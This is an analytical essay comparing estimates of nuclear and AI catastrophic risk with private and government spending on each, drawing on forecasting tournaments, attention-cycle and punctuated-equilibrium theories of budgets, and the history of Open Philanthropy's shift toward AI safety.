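The best paired estimates of nuclear and AI risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. It asked about both risks at the same time and used the same definitions for each. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The 169 participants were 80 experts in fields such as nuclear weapons and AI and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate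 short-term predictions. They debated in teams and could revise their forecasts, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group toward the other.

The median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The figure for AI was 2.13%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The estimate for extinction was higher for AI, at 0.38%, than for nuclear weapons, at 0.074%. Many participants thought some people in the Southern Hemisphere or on remote islands would survive even a war between great powers. Some thought an advanced AI might use up resources people need to survive, or make the planet uninhabitable, leaving fewer places to hide.

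Experts ranked AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons, and the chance of extinction at 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But these estimates come from separate groups, about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts, each judging its own subject. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that half the experts dropped out. Those who stayed may have been unusually worried about AI.

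The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Both groups considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Superforecasters estimated the risk at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, while experts estimated 1% and 0.35%.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice* are much further apart, at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war over the next hundred years. They are for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. These are one author's judgments, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that even this may understate the uncertainty, and that it is unclear whether the AI figure covers people deliberately misusing AI.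 In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said his nuclear figure was low partly because there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction.

In a later study of nuclear risk alone, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%. In the tournament, a similar group of superforecasters had given a higher chance, 1.83% by 2050, to an event that would kill some 800 million people, even though an event that kills at least 10 million should be more likely. The five extra years explain little of that gap. A twofold difference between two such estimates is therefore not very informative.

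The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most recent survey, from May and June 2026. A panel of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the tournament's 10% threshold, at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant. The survey has no separate nuclear estimate, but the experts attributed about two-thirds of the total danger from all causes to AI in the rapid case and 30% in the slow case. For the median expert, nuclear war must therefore be a smaller risk than AI in the rapid case, where it shares the remaining third with pandemics and everything else, but it could be a larger risk in the slow case.

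### Spending per percentage point

Neglectedness is annual spending divided by estimated risk. When the nuclear and AI probabilities refer to the same outcome, the size of the harm cancels out of the comparison, leaving spending divided by the probability in percentage points.

Private nuclear grants have totaled about $30 million a year since MacArthur's exit. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* uses the same figure. AI safety grants were about $500 million in 2025. Government nuclear funding is about $3 billion. That total covers the US DNN account and Cooperative Threat Reduction for FY2026, the IAEA's verification, safety and security programs, and the CTBTO. It includes some biological work and omits what countries other than the US spend at home. The British, American and Canadian AI institutes have about $100 million between them, before Britain's October increase.

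Superforecasters estimate a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of AI catastrophe. Philanthropic funding is $30 million for nuclear risk and $500 million for AI risk, or $7.5 million and $235 million per percentage point, so AI is about 31 times better funded relative to estimated risk. Adding government money raises the totals to $3,030 million for nuclear risk and $600 million for AI, or $758 million and $282 million per percentage point, which makes nuclear risk about 2.7 times better funded.

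The table repeats the calculation for six pairs of estimates. Spending is in millions of dollars per percentage point, and bold marks the better-funded danger.

| Estimate | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Philanthropy, nuclear | Philanthropy, AI | All spending, nuclear | All spending, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 60 | **50,000** | 6,060 | **60,000** |
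| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 7.5 | **235** | **758** | 282 |
| Experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 12% | 3.8 | **42** | **379** | 50 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 405 | **1,316** | **40,900** | 1,579 |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | 55 | **167** | **5,510** | 200 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | **300** | 50 | **30,300** | 60 |

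In the four rows that use the tournament's 2100 estimates, AI safety receives more donor money relative to its risk, but nuclear security receives more once government money is included. Under Ord's estimates, nuclear security receives more relative to its risk on both measures, because he considered AI 100 times more dangerous and donors give it only about 17 times as much. Under the superforecasters' 2030 estimates, AI safety receives more on both.

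Readers with other estimates can compare them with two thresholds. Private funding is proportional to risk if an AI catastrophe is about 17 times as likely as a nuclear one, while total spending is proportional if a nuclear catastrophe is about five times as likely as an AI one. Few people could believe both, so on almost any view of the risks, at least one of private funding and total spending is out of proportion to risk.

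The 2030 row is the least reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Using 1% instead of 0.01% would cut AI's figure to $600 million per percentage point, below nuclear security's.

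Other rows depend on what counts as spending. If donors commit the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, AI's total under the superforecasters' 2100 estimate of catastrophe rises to about $915 million per point, above the nuclear figure, though much of that money will pay for work in later years. Including AI companies' own safety work, which the totals exclude, would also put AI above the nuclear figure if that work costs more than about $1 billion a year. Counting Weapons Activities as risk reduction, as supporters of deterrence would, multiplies the nuclear totals by almost eight but doesn't change the ranking in any row.

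A narrower nuclear total is also defensible. Much of the DNN account pays for protecting material from theft and preparing for terrorist attacks, but several tournament participants ruled out terrorism as a cause of catastrophe because killing a tenth of humanity would take hundreds of weapons or a severe nuclear winter. A total limited to philanthropy, IAEA verification, the CTBTO and the NNSA's Nonproliferation and Arms Control program is about $573 million. That is $143 million per point under the superforecasters' 2100 estimate, half of AI's figure. Under the experts' estimate, nuclear work would still receive more per point, at $72 million against $50 million for AI.

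This narrow total probably leaves out too much. It covers international inspectors and test monitoring but omits the NNSA's research on detecting foreign weapons programs, which also helps stop more countries from getting the bomb. The spread of nuclear weapons affects the risk of a large war. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe by half.

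### Why the ratio is weak evidence

The probabilities describe a world in which governments already spend billions on nuclear security. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would be 8% without that work and is 4% with it. Dividing spending by 4 rather than 8 makes the program look twice as well funded. The more risk a program removes, the less neglected the remaining risk looks. A program that cut the chance to 0.1% would look hugely overfunded, and moving its money elsewhere for that reason could bring the danger back.

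AI safety spending is too recent to have had decades of such effects, but estimates of AI risk also depend on expected future safety work. Tournament participants who were less worried about AI argued that the safety field would keep growing. If funders cut spending because the estimates are low, the field might grow less than those participants expected, and the risk could be higher than they estimated.

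A second weakness is that the ratio measures average spending, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Williams and colleagues provide a rare example for nuclear risk, asking experts about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3.75%, and that spending $500 million to get it adopted would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. That spending would reduce expected risk by 10% of 1.25 percentage points, or 0.125 points, so removing one point of risk this way would cost about $4 billion.

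The superforecasters' medians make the network look about ten times more expensive. They put the risk at 1%, thought the network would cut it by 15%, and expected the money to raise the chance of adoption from 10% to 18%. Together, these figures imply that the money would lower the risk by 0.012 percentage points, at about $42 billion per point. Another policy would have each nuclear-armed state review how its weapons might be used by accident or mistake. That would cost about $3.3 billion per point by the experts' figures and $167 billion by the superforecasters'. Multiplying medians is crude, because there may be no participant who holds that combination of views. Still, whether the $500 million looks like a reasonable purchase or a very poor one depends on whose estimates are used. Donors gave AI safety roughly the same amount in all of 2025.

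How the money is spent also matters, because a field could receive a great deal of it per point of risk and spend it on policies that would barely reduce the danger. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of the same research, reports that participants saw relatively little benefit in two widely discussed reforms: a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them.

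The largest problem is the probabilities themselves. Nobody can check a long-range forecast for decades, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Hadshar warns that this may only show that superforecasters know one another's opinions well. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions, which gives no strong reason to prefer either group's estimates.

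In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through the arguments, and their estimates were still far apart afterward. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the skeptics' as 0.12%. With total AI safety spending of $600 million, that is $30 million per percentage point of estimated risk for the concerned group and $5 billion for the skeptics.

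Nuclear estimates can draw on a longer history, but that history contains no catastrophe of the kind the tournament asked about, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Participants who started from a count of zero catastrophes reached very different answers from those who counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis. They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. This disagreement may be why experts and superforecasters differed twofold on nuclear catastrophe but more than sevenfold on extinction.

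Even the annual chance of any nuclear war is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Founders Pledge cites an estimate of about 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. Over 75 years, a constant annual risk of 0.1% gives about a 7% chance of at least one nuclear war, 1% gives a 53% chance, and 10% makes one almost certain.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its staff thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, since experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the ranking in the table.

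The two risks also overlap. Some participants described an AI system causing a nuclear war, which could count toward both estimates. Work to keep AI out of launch decisions would then reduce both risks, and assigning its cost to one field would be arbitrary.

### Comparing the table with the novelty claim

If funding follows estimated risk, spending per percentage point of risk should be roughly equal for AI and nuclear weapons under each pair of estimates. If funders instead favor newer risks, AI safety should receive more per point under most estimates, at least from private donors. Higher spending per point on reducing nuclear risk would be evidence against that explanation.

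Private giving fits the novelty claim in five of the six rows. The gap is largest for catastrophe and shrinks to about three to one for extinction, the outcome many AI safety donors care about most. The probabilities are so uncertain that a gap of three to one is hard to distinguish from funding in proportion to risk. Under Ord's estimates, which are well known in effective altruism, donors give AI too little. The table therefore supports the novelty claim only if donors worry mainly about mass death and think AI is not much more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

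In five rows of the table, total spending is evidence against the claim that money follows estimated risk. This is unsurprising, since government budgets change slowly and the nuclear programs had decades to grow before AI safety existed.

Changes over time are a better test than a single year's figures. AI safety philanthropy has grown more than tenfold since 2019, but experts' estimates of the danger have not clearly risen. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022, while the 2026 panel put it at 10% even if progress is rapid. The panels differ, and donors may believe the danger will arrive sooner, which a forecast for 2100 would not show. But the published probabilities alone do not explain growth on that scale.

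Private nuclear funding fell as the perceived danger rose. Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, just as MacArthur's funding was ending. Williams and colleagues cite polls in which the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. Donors responding to either estimated risk or public alarm should have given more, so neither explains the decline well.

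The table also cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of neglectedness. A donor who looked at all spending would see AI as the less well-funded danger in five of the six rows. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned similarly. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers.

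Those answers date from 2022, when AI safety had far less money. If most of the commitments expected for 2026 are spent, a donor who accepts the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe and wants to help the more neglected field would have reason to switch to nuclear work.

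## Attention cycles and sudden changes in budgets

Neither donors nor governments spend in proportion to estimated risk. Political scientists have two well-known explanations for such mismatches. One is that the public loses interest in problems before anyone has solved them. The other is that governments neglect most problems most of the time and then overreact to a few.

### Downs's five stages

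Public interest in the environment surged in the United States around 1970, much faster than the environment itself changed. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that this was typical of domestic problems and described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery.** A dramatic event or series of events frightens people, who are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
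3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

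Downs thought that problems likely to fade from public attention have three features: they hurt a minority much more than everyone else, they result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting. Nuclear danger fits the first feature poorly, because a large war would threaten nearly everyone. But Downs reasoned that people lose interest in harms they do not feel, and this also applies to a war that has not happened.

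Funding can continue after public interest fades. Downs pointed out that agencies and programs created at the peak of interest usually survive it, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered. The older problem can also become attached to a newer concern. Cooperative Threat Reduction, for example, outlived the alarm of 1991, and its supporters later defended it as a way to fight terrorism.

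Downs's own example of a surviving agency was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the antipoverty agency of the 1960s. Congress replaced it a few years after he wrote and abolished its successor in 1981. Broader evidence supports him better. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) classified 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, including defense and international affairs, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of that later activity replaced or closed agencies, so it is a better measure of continued political interest than of funding.

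### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change abruptly. In their account, officials have limited attention, so they act only on the few warnings that seem most urgent. The problems they ignore may grow. When one finally gets their attention, they have years of neglect to make up for and may overcorrect.

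Institutional friction, the difficulty of getting several bodies to agree on a decision, makes this worse. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A committee can hold a hearing within weeks, but changing a budget takes both chambers and the president. For FY2026, the House proposed cutting the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account by 17%, but the final law cut it by 1%.

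Friction usually keeps existing policy in place, but events can overwhelm it. Baumgartner (2012) argues in *Discrediting the Status Quo* that large changes become possible when a policy has visibly failed and a credible alternative gains support. That describes late 1991 well, when the Soviet collapse had made the old approach to Soviet weapons obsolete and Ashton Carter's team at Harvard had just finished a study of what could go wrong.

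Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that if budgets moved only by small adjustments, the yearly percentage changes would form a bell curve. The theory predicts that uneven attention will produce more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve has, and fewer moderate ones. Researchers test this by pooling the changes from many programs over many years and measuring how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

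The usual measure is L-kurtosis, which compares the average gaps between four yearly changes drawn at random and put in order. If changes were spread evenly over a range, the gap between the highest and lowest would average three times the gap between the middle two, and L-kurtosis would be zero. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and rises toward 1 as the outer gap grows relative to the inner one, which happens when most changes are nearly identical and a few are extreme.

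*How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) calculates a score of 0.586 from 3,699 inflation-adjusted yearly changes in 60 categories of US spending between 1947 and 2014. In similar data ending in 2008, Baumgartner found that the great majority of changes fell between −5% and +15%. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) reports the same general pattern in many Western democracies.

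Segal and Baumgartner also checked whether gradual trends would weaken the result. About 65% of the changes belonged to runs of at least four years in one direction, but these runs also contained jumps, and their score was almost the same as that of the other changes. Growth was much more concentrated than decline, so a program is more likely to start with a sudden increase than to end with a sudden cut. Six of the 202 long periods of growth accounted for half of the total percentage growth, while half of the decline was spread over more than a quarter of the long periods of decline.

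### The nonproliferation account as an example

The table applies the first step of the test to the DNN account, using the same inflation adjustment as the earlier budget tables.

| Change from previous year, after inflation | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | +4% | −36% | −3% | −21% |
| Global Material Security | −5% | −9% | +4% | −28% |
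| Research and development | −3% | −1% | +1% | −2% |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | +4% | +2% | −3% | +25% |
| **Account total** | **+1%** | **−10%** | **−4%** | **−2%** |

Funding for Global Material Security grew 6.8% in cash terms in FY2026 (525.3 ÷ 492.0 = 1.068), or about 4% after adjusting for 3% inflation (1.068 ÷ 1.03 = 1.037). Ten of the twelve enacted changes to the four programs' budgets fall between −5% and +15%, and one is very large, which resembles the national pattern.

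Twelve changes cannot establish a punctuation, though. Segal and Baumgartner stress that the test needs several hundred observations and that no objective rule defines a large change within a single series. The 36% cut does not clearly reflect a loss of attention either, because the administration had expected the program to need less money.

Accounting changes can also create false jumps. If Congress moved $470 million of counterterrorism work into an account that held $2.02 billion, the account would appear to grow by 23% without anyone doing more work. Researchers avoid this by using categories with constant definitions. They also leave out very small budgets, where a modest change in dollars is a huge change in percentage terms. Segal and Baumgartner exclude changes from a base below $100 million in 2009 dollars, which would rule out the American AI center and its $10 million budget.

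### Panic and neglect

Public health officials describe a similar cycle in pandemic preparation. An outbreak brings emergency money and promises of lasting reform, but interest fades before governments build the promised defenses. Edwards (2017), in *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, reports Jim Kim's complaint that only Japan and Germany still backed the bank's new pandemic fund, down from 15 donors when he first proposed it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, the bank's board had approved $200 million in nine days.

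Persbo and Seyle see a similar tendency in the nuclear field. They think people overestimate vivid threats, as in the alarmist forecasts of nuclear war when Russia invaded Ukraine, and discount slow ones, such as the steady erosion of the field's funding. Their comparison fits the neglect better than the panic, because the alarm of 2022 brought very little money from private donors, while the Ebola panic brought a great deal.

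The comparison also fits philanthropy better than government, because foundations can end their spending with a board vote, while treaties and dues help sustain government spending. IAEA members have frozen the agency's budget in cash terms, but they have not abandoned inspections between crises as donors abandoned Kim's fund.

### Did nuclear money follow attention?

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, the share naming fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions rose from 3% in October 1982 to 27% in January 1985. It was still 23% in April 1987, then dropped to 5% by September 1988 and 2% by May 1989.

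The peak overstates concern about nuclear weapons. General international problems drew 11% in early 1984 but have no separate figure in the table for 1985 through 1987, so some of those answers were probably counted with fear of war. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that in January 1986, 30% of Americans named international tensions, but only 11% specifically meant nuclear war and the arms race.

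People can also believe a danger is real without paying much attention to it. About a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency, 63% of respondents in TIME's poll *America's Fretful Mood* saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere within five years. Yet in October 1982, 61% of Gallup's respondents named unemployment as the leading problem. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war, even in the mid-1980s. Their beliefs had changed very little since 1945, while the number of surveys on the subject rose and fell with magazine coverage.

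Private funding followed this rise and fall in public attention fairly closely. Ploughshares, Carnegie and MacArthur began their nuclear work between 1981 and 1984, before public concern about war peaked in Gallup's polls. By 1994, when fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war as the top problem, the number of foundations working in international security had fallen by two-thirds. Donors began funding this work within a year or two of the rise in attention and took several more years to leave.

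*Peace Protest and Policy* contrasts the huge swings in antinuclear protest with American nuclear weapons policy, which stayed relatively stable for four decades. Friction would produce this pattern, although supporters of deterrence would say that the policy stayed the same because it worked.

The creation of Cooperative Threat Reduction in 1991 shows that money can arrive without broad public attention. In March 1991, 2% of Gallup's respondents named war or international tensions as the country's most important problem. In March 1992, four months after Congress passed the program, 3% named international problems of any kind and 42% named the economy. Close attention from a few senators and experts was enough to create the program. Spending then accelerated in the mid-1990s, when public concern was close to zero.

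After September 11, 2001, nuclear terrorism became a major political concern, but funding to prevent it did not consistently rise. Adjusted for inflation, the amount Congress authorized for Cooperative Threat Reduction for FY2012 was about the same as the administration had requested for FY2002, before the attacks. The program's purposes changed more than its budget. The agreement to speed up security work at Russian nuclear sites came in February 2005, more than three years after the attacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's spending fell by half between 2001 and 2003, while fear of terrorism was still intense.

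The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 raised attention among officials rather than the public. For *Empowering Congress on Nuclear Security*, Brosnan, Semmel and colleagues (2018) gathered views from more than 100 congressional staff members and found that interest had dropped sharply after the last summit. Hearings were rare, and most staff rated their own knowledge of nuclear security as mediocre to poor. Brosnan and colleagues wanted Congress to do more, and the MacArthur Foundation paid for their study. They also record that the Obama administration proposed significant cuts in its second term, when two of the four summits took place, so the later drop in attention cannot have caused those cuts.

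Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the sharpest recent burst of public attention to the nuclear threat. Orlando wrote in Discover magazine that Google searches for "nuclear war" jumped on February 24, 2022, again when Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on alert, and again after Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia power plant. Fox and Fingerhut (2022) reported in *Nuclear fears in US amid Russia-Ukraine war* that close to half of Americans were very concerned in March that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons.

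Public interest in the war in Ukraine faded quickly. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Trending?* found that Ukraine-related hashtags trended on Twitter in every country studied on the day of the invasion, but in only 3% of them two weeks later. The Pew Research Center's *As war in Ukraine continues, Americans’ concerns about it have lessened* (2022) found that Americans were less worried about the war by September. In October, a pollster told The Hill (2022) that nuclear war was "kind of an abstract fear" compared with the price of gasoline.

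Congress gave the NNSA emergency money for Ukraine seven and ten months after the invasion, but the regular nonproliferation budget did not keep rising. The main new effort by donors, Carnegie's consortium, took more than three years. The response may have differed from that of the 1980s because high concern then lasted at least two years, long enough for a foundation to hire staff and set up a program. Concern that lasts only a few weeks may fade before a foundation's board meets.

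Some political attention has since returned. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* lists several hearings on arms control and nuclear risk in the Congress that began in 2025, including a Senate hearing that December. Funding for the nonproliferation account still fell in the law passed the following month.

Attention affects research as well as budgets. Psychologists published almost nothing on nuclear risk between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*. A long period of neglect can therefore leave experts with less evidence for judging whether a risk deserved more attention.

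### AI since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 looks like Downs's "alarmed discovery" stage, since experts had worried about AI for years before the public did. But the public's enthusiasm was largely for the technology itself, while Downs meant confidence that society could fix the problem. Many people also benefit from the AI systems that create the danger, and Downs thought problems with this feature were hard to solve.

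Private funding for AI safety began growing rapidly well before ChatGPT's release. Spending by organizations working on the dangers of superintelligent AI grew by about 94% a year between 2014 and 2016. An earlier, smaller wave of attention might explain this growth, since Nick Bostrom's widely discussed book on superintelligence appeared in 2014. The main funders' giving rose by 90% in 2025, a far larger increase in dollars but no faster a rate.

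The timing of AI safety grants also fits poorly with the idea that donors respond to novelty, measured as a year's coverage divided by the average for the previous ten years. If AI received 1 unit of coverage a year through 2022 and 10 units every year afterward, the ratio would be 10 in 2023. By 2026 it would fall to 2.7, because the previous ten years would include three high years and average 3.7 units. Yet the largest increases in grants came in 2025 and 2026. Either coverage kept rising steeply, or donors respond to novelty with a delay of two or three years, or something else drove the increases.

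Governments reacted to AI risk sooner than punctuated equilibrium might suggest, but with small sums. Creating a small office requires much less agreement than giving it a large budget. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023. In March 2024, the US Energy Department asked for money to test language models. This tied an old nuclear program to a newer concern, much as Downs described. The American center had at most $10 million in FY2026.

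The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but negotiators wrote its rules for the most capable general-purpose models afterward. The Commission could not fine the makers of these models until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

The British institute's budget comes closest to a punctuation, a sudden large change. It fell 13% in 2026/27, and it will rise 67% in 2027/28 if the government spreads October's extra money over the following three years. The security incidents that preceded the increase may have discredited the plan to hold the budget flat. But the institute's history is so short that these changes could also be ordinary instability in a new program.

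### Objections to the theories

Downs's stages are easy to fit to events in hindsight. He gave no durations and allowed for revivals in the last stage, so almost any rise and fall matches. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes several distinct cycles of American engagement with the nuclear threat. A reader could count the later ones as new cycles or as revivals of the first, and claim in either case that they confirm the theory. Peters and Hogwood noticed a related ambiguity in Downs, who wrote that the cycle affects most key domestic problems but also that not all major problems go through it.

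Many issues also get new policies without much public attention, or attention without new policies. A study of 268 histories of American domestic policy since 1945, published by the political science site Good Authority, found that Congress, presidents and courts were no more likely to make significant changes on an issue when the public considered it the country's top problem. This seems to conflict with Peters and Hogwood, who linked agency changes to public concern. Both findings can be true if governments respond to public concern more readily by reorganizing agencies than by changing what the agencies do.

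A different weakness of punctuated equilibrium is that a high L-kurtosis shows that budgets change unevenly, but not that attention is the cause. Wars, recessions and completed projects also occur unevenly, so even a government that responded perfectly to them would sometimes change its budget suddenly.

The hardest problem is telling whether attention changed because the danger did or only because the public mood did. Gallup's figure for fear of war fell from 23% in April 1987 to 5% in September 1988. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Americans may have lost interest in nuclear war or noticed that it had become less likely. Foundations that left the field in those years could have been responding to public interest or to evidence about the risk. The same ambiguity affects AI, because each more capable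 model gives journalists something to report and experts a new reason for concern.

Cases in which attention and perceived danger move in different directions are more informative. Public interest dropped after the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, but the share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years roughly doubled between February 2022 and February 2024. Private nuclear funding did not recover in those two years. This is some evidence that donors pay to reduce a danger only if it stays prominent as well as seeming likely.

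## Why AI risk draws more private money than nuclear risk

Donors gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025. Private grants for nuclear security total $30 million to $45 million a year, and the higher figure is Longview Philanthropy's current estimate. AI safety therefore receives 11 to 17 times as much. One funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for most of the difference. Without its grants, the ratio would be between three and five to one. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, compared the two risks a decade ago and published its reasoning.

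### The choice between 2014 and 2016

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) judged possible disasters by their importance, how much other funders were already doing, and how much extra money could achieve. He thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme harm as the causes he preferred, but he set them aside because other donors already worked on them. His first choice was biosecurity, followed by geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and AI, which he was unsure about.

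Open Philanthropy (2015) still ranked biosecurity first. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI would get more senior staff time than any other cause. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives his reasons at length.

The table compares the four causes at the time of the choice. The early figures come mainly from Berger and from Coefficient Giving's review of nuclear weapons policy.

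| Cause | Private money around 2014 | Government money around 2014 | Coefficient's later commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About $31 million a year | $1.9 billion requested for NNSA nonproliferation, FY2016 | Occasional grants |
| Biosecurity | Under $10 million a year | About $5 billion in the United States | At least $150 million in 2026 |
| Geoengineering | Under $10 million a year | Most of about $10 million worldwide | No program of its own |
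| AI | Under $2 million a year | Very little | More than $1 billion in 2026 |

The last column relies partly on Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, the record of a 2022 grant. It lists programs for AI and biosecurity but none for geoengineering or nuclear weapons.

### Novelty

The timing is some evidence that donors are drawn to new risks. Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence appeared in 2014, public warnings about AI multiplied, and within two years Open Philanthropy had moved AI from third place to first. Nuclear fundraisers also seem to believe that new dangers attract donors. Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund puts AI-enabled targeting and other new military technology first among its priorities, ahead of competition over arsenal size.

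Some donors funded work on AI risk long before AI attracted wide public attention. This suggests that novelty was not the main cause, since donors drawn by novelty should have followed the publicity and one another's enthusiasm. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a field that began with a few of these early private donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to speed up the creation of human-level AI, turned to the dangers of such systems in 2005.

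Novelty also does not explain how Open Philanthropy reacted to publicity. An open letter after a 2015 conference persuaded it that many experts saw real risks in AI. But when Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research on those risks, Open Philanthropy became less sure that any gaps remained for it to fill. A donor drawn by excitement would have treated the gift as a reason to join in. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether gaps remained in biosecurity after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Karnofsky disliked much of the press coverage of AI risk, which he thought exaggerated the danger and might bring premature regulation.

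The funder treated a danger's newness as evidence about how large the risk was. Berger pointed out that if humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of lasting 300,000 years. Old natural dangers are therefore unlikely to be very large, but humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies.

That is a good reason to worry more about technology than about volcanoes. It gives little reason to worry more about AI than about nuclear weapons, because eight decades without a nuclear war is also a short record, and could easily have happened even if the risk were 1% a year.

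### The chance of extinction

Many AI safety donors care most about disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because those would also deprive every later generation of its future. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. According to Founders Pledge, some analysts therefore give nuclear war less weight, reasoning that stored resources might last long enough for survivors to rebuild, populations might settle at a level the remaining resources could support, and scattered groups are unlikely to all die out. Founders Pledge itself thinks this is too optimistic, because a collapse could be permanent, or the civilization that recovered could have much worse prospects.

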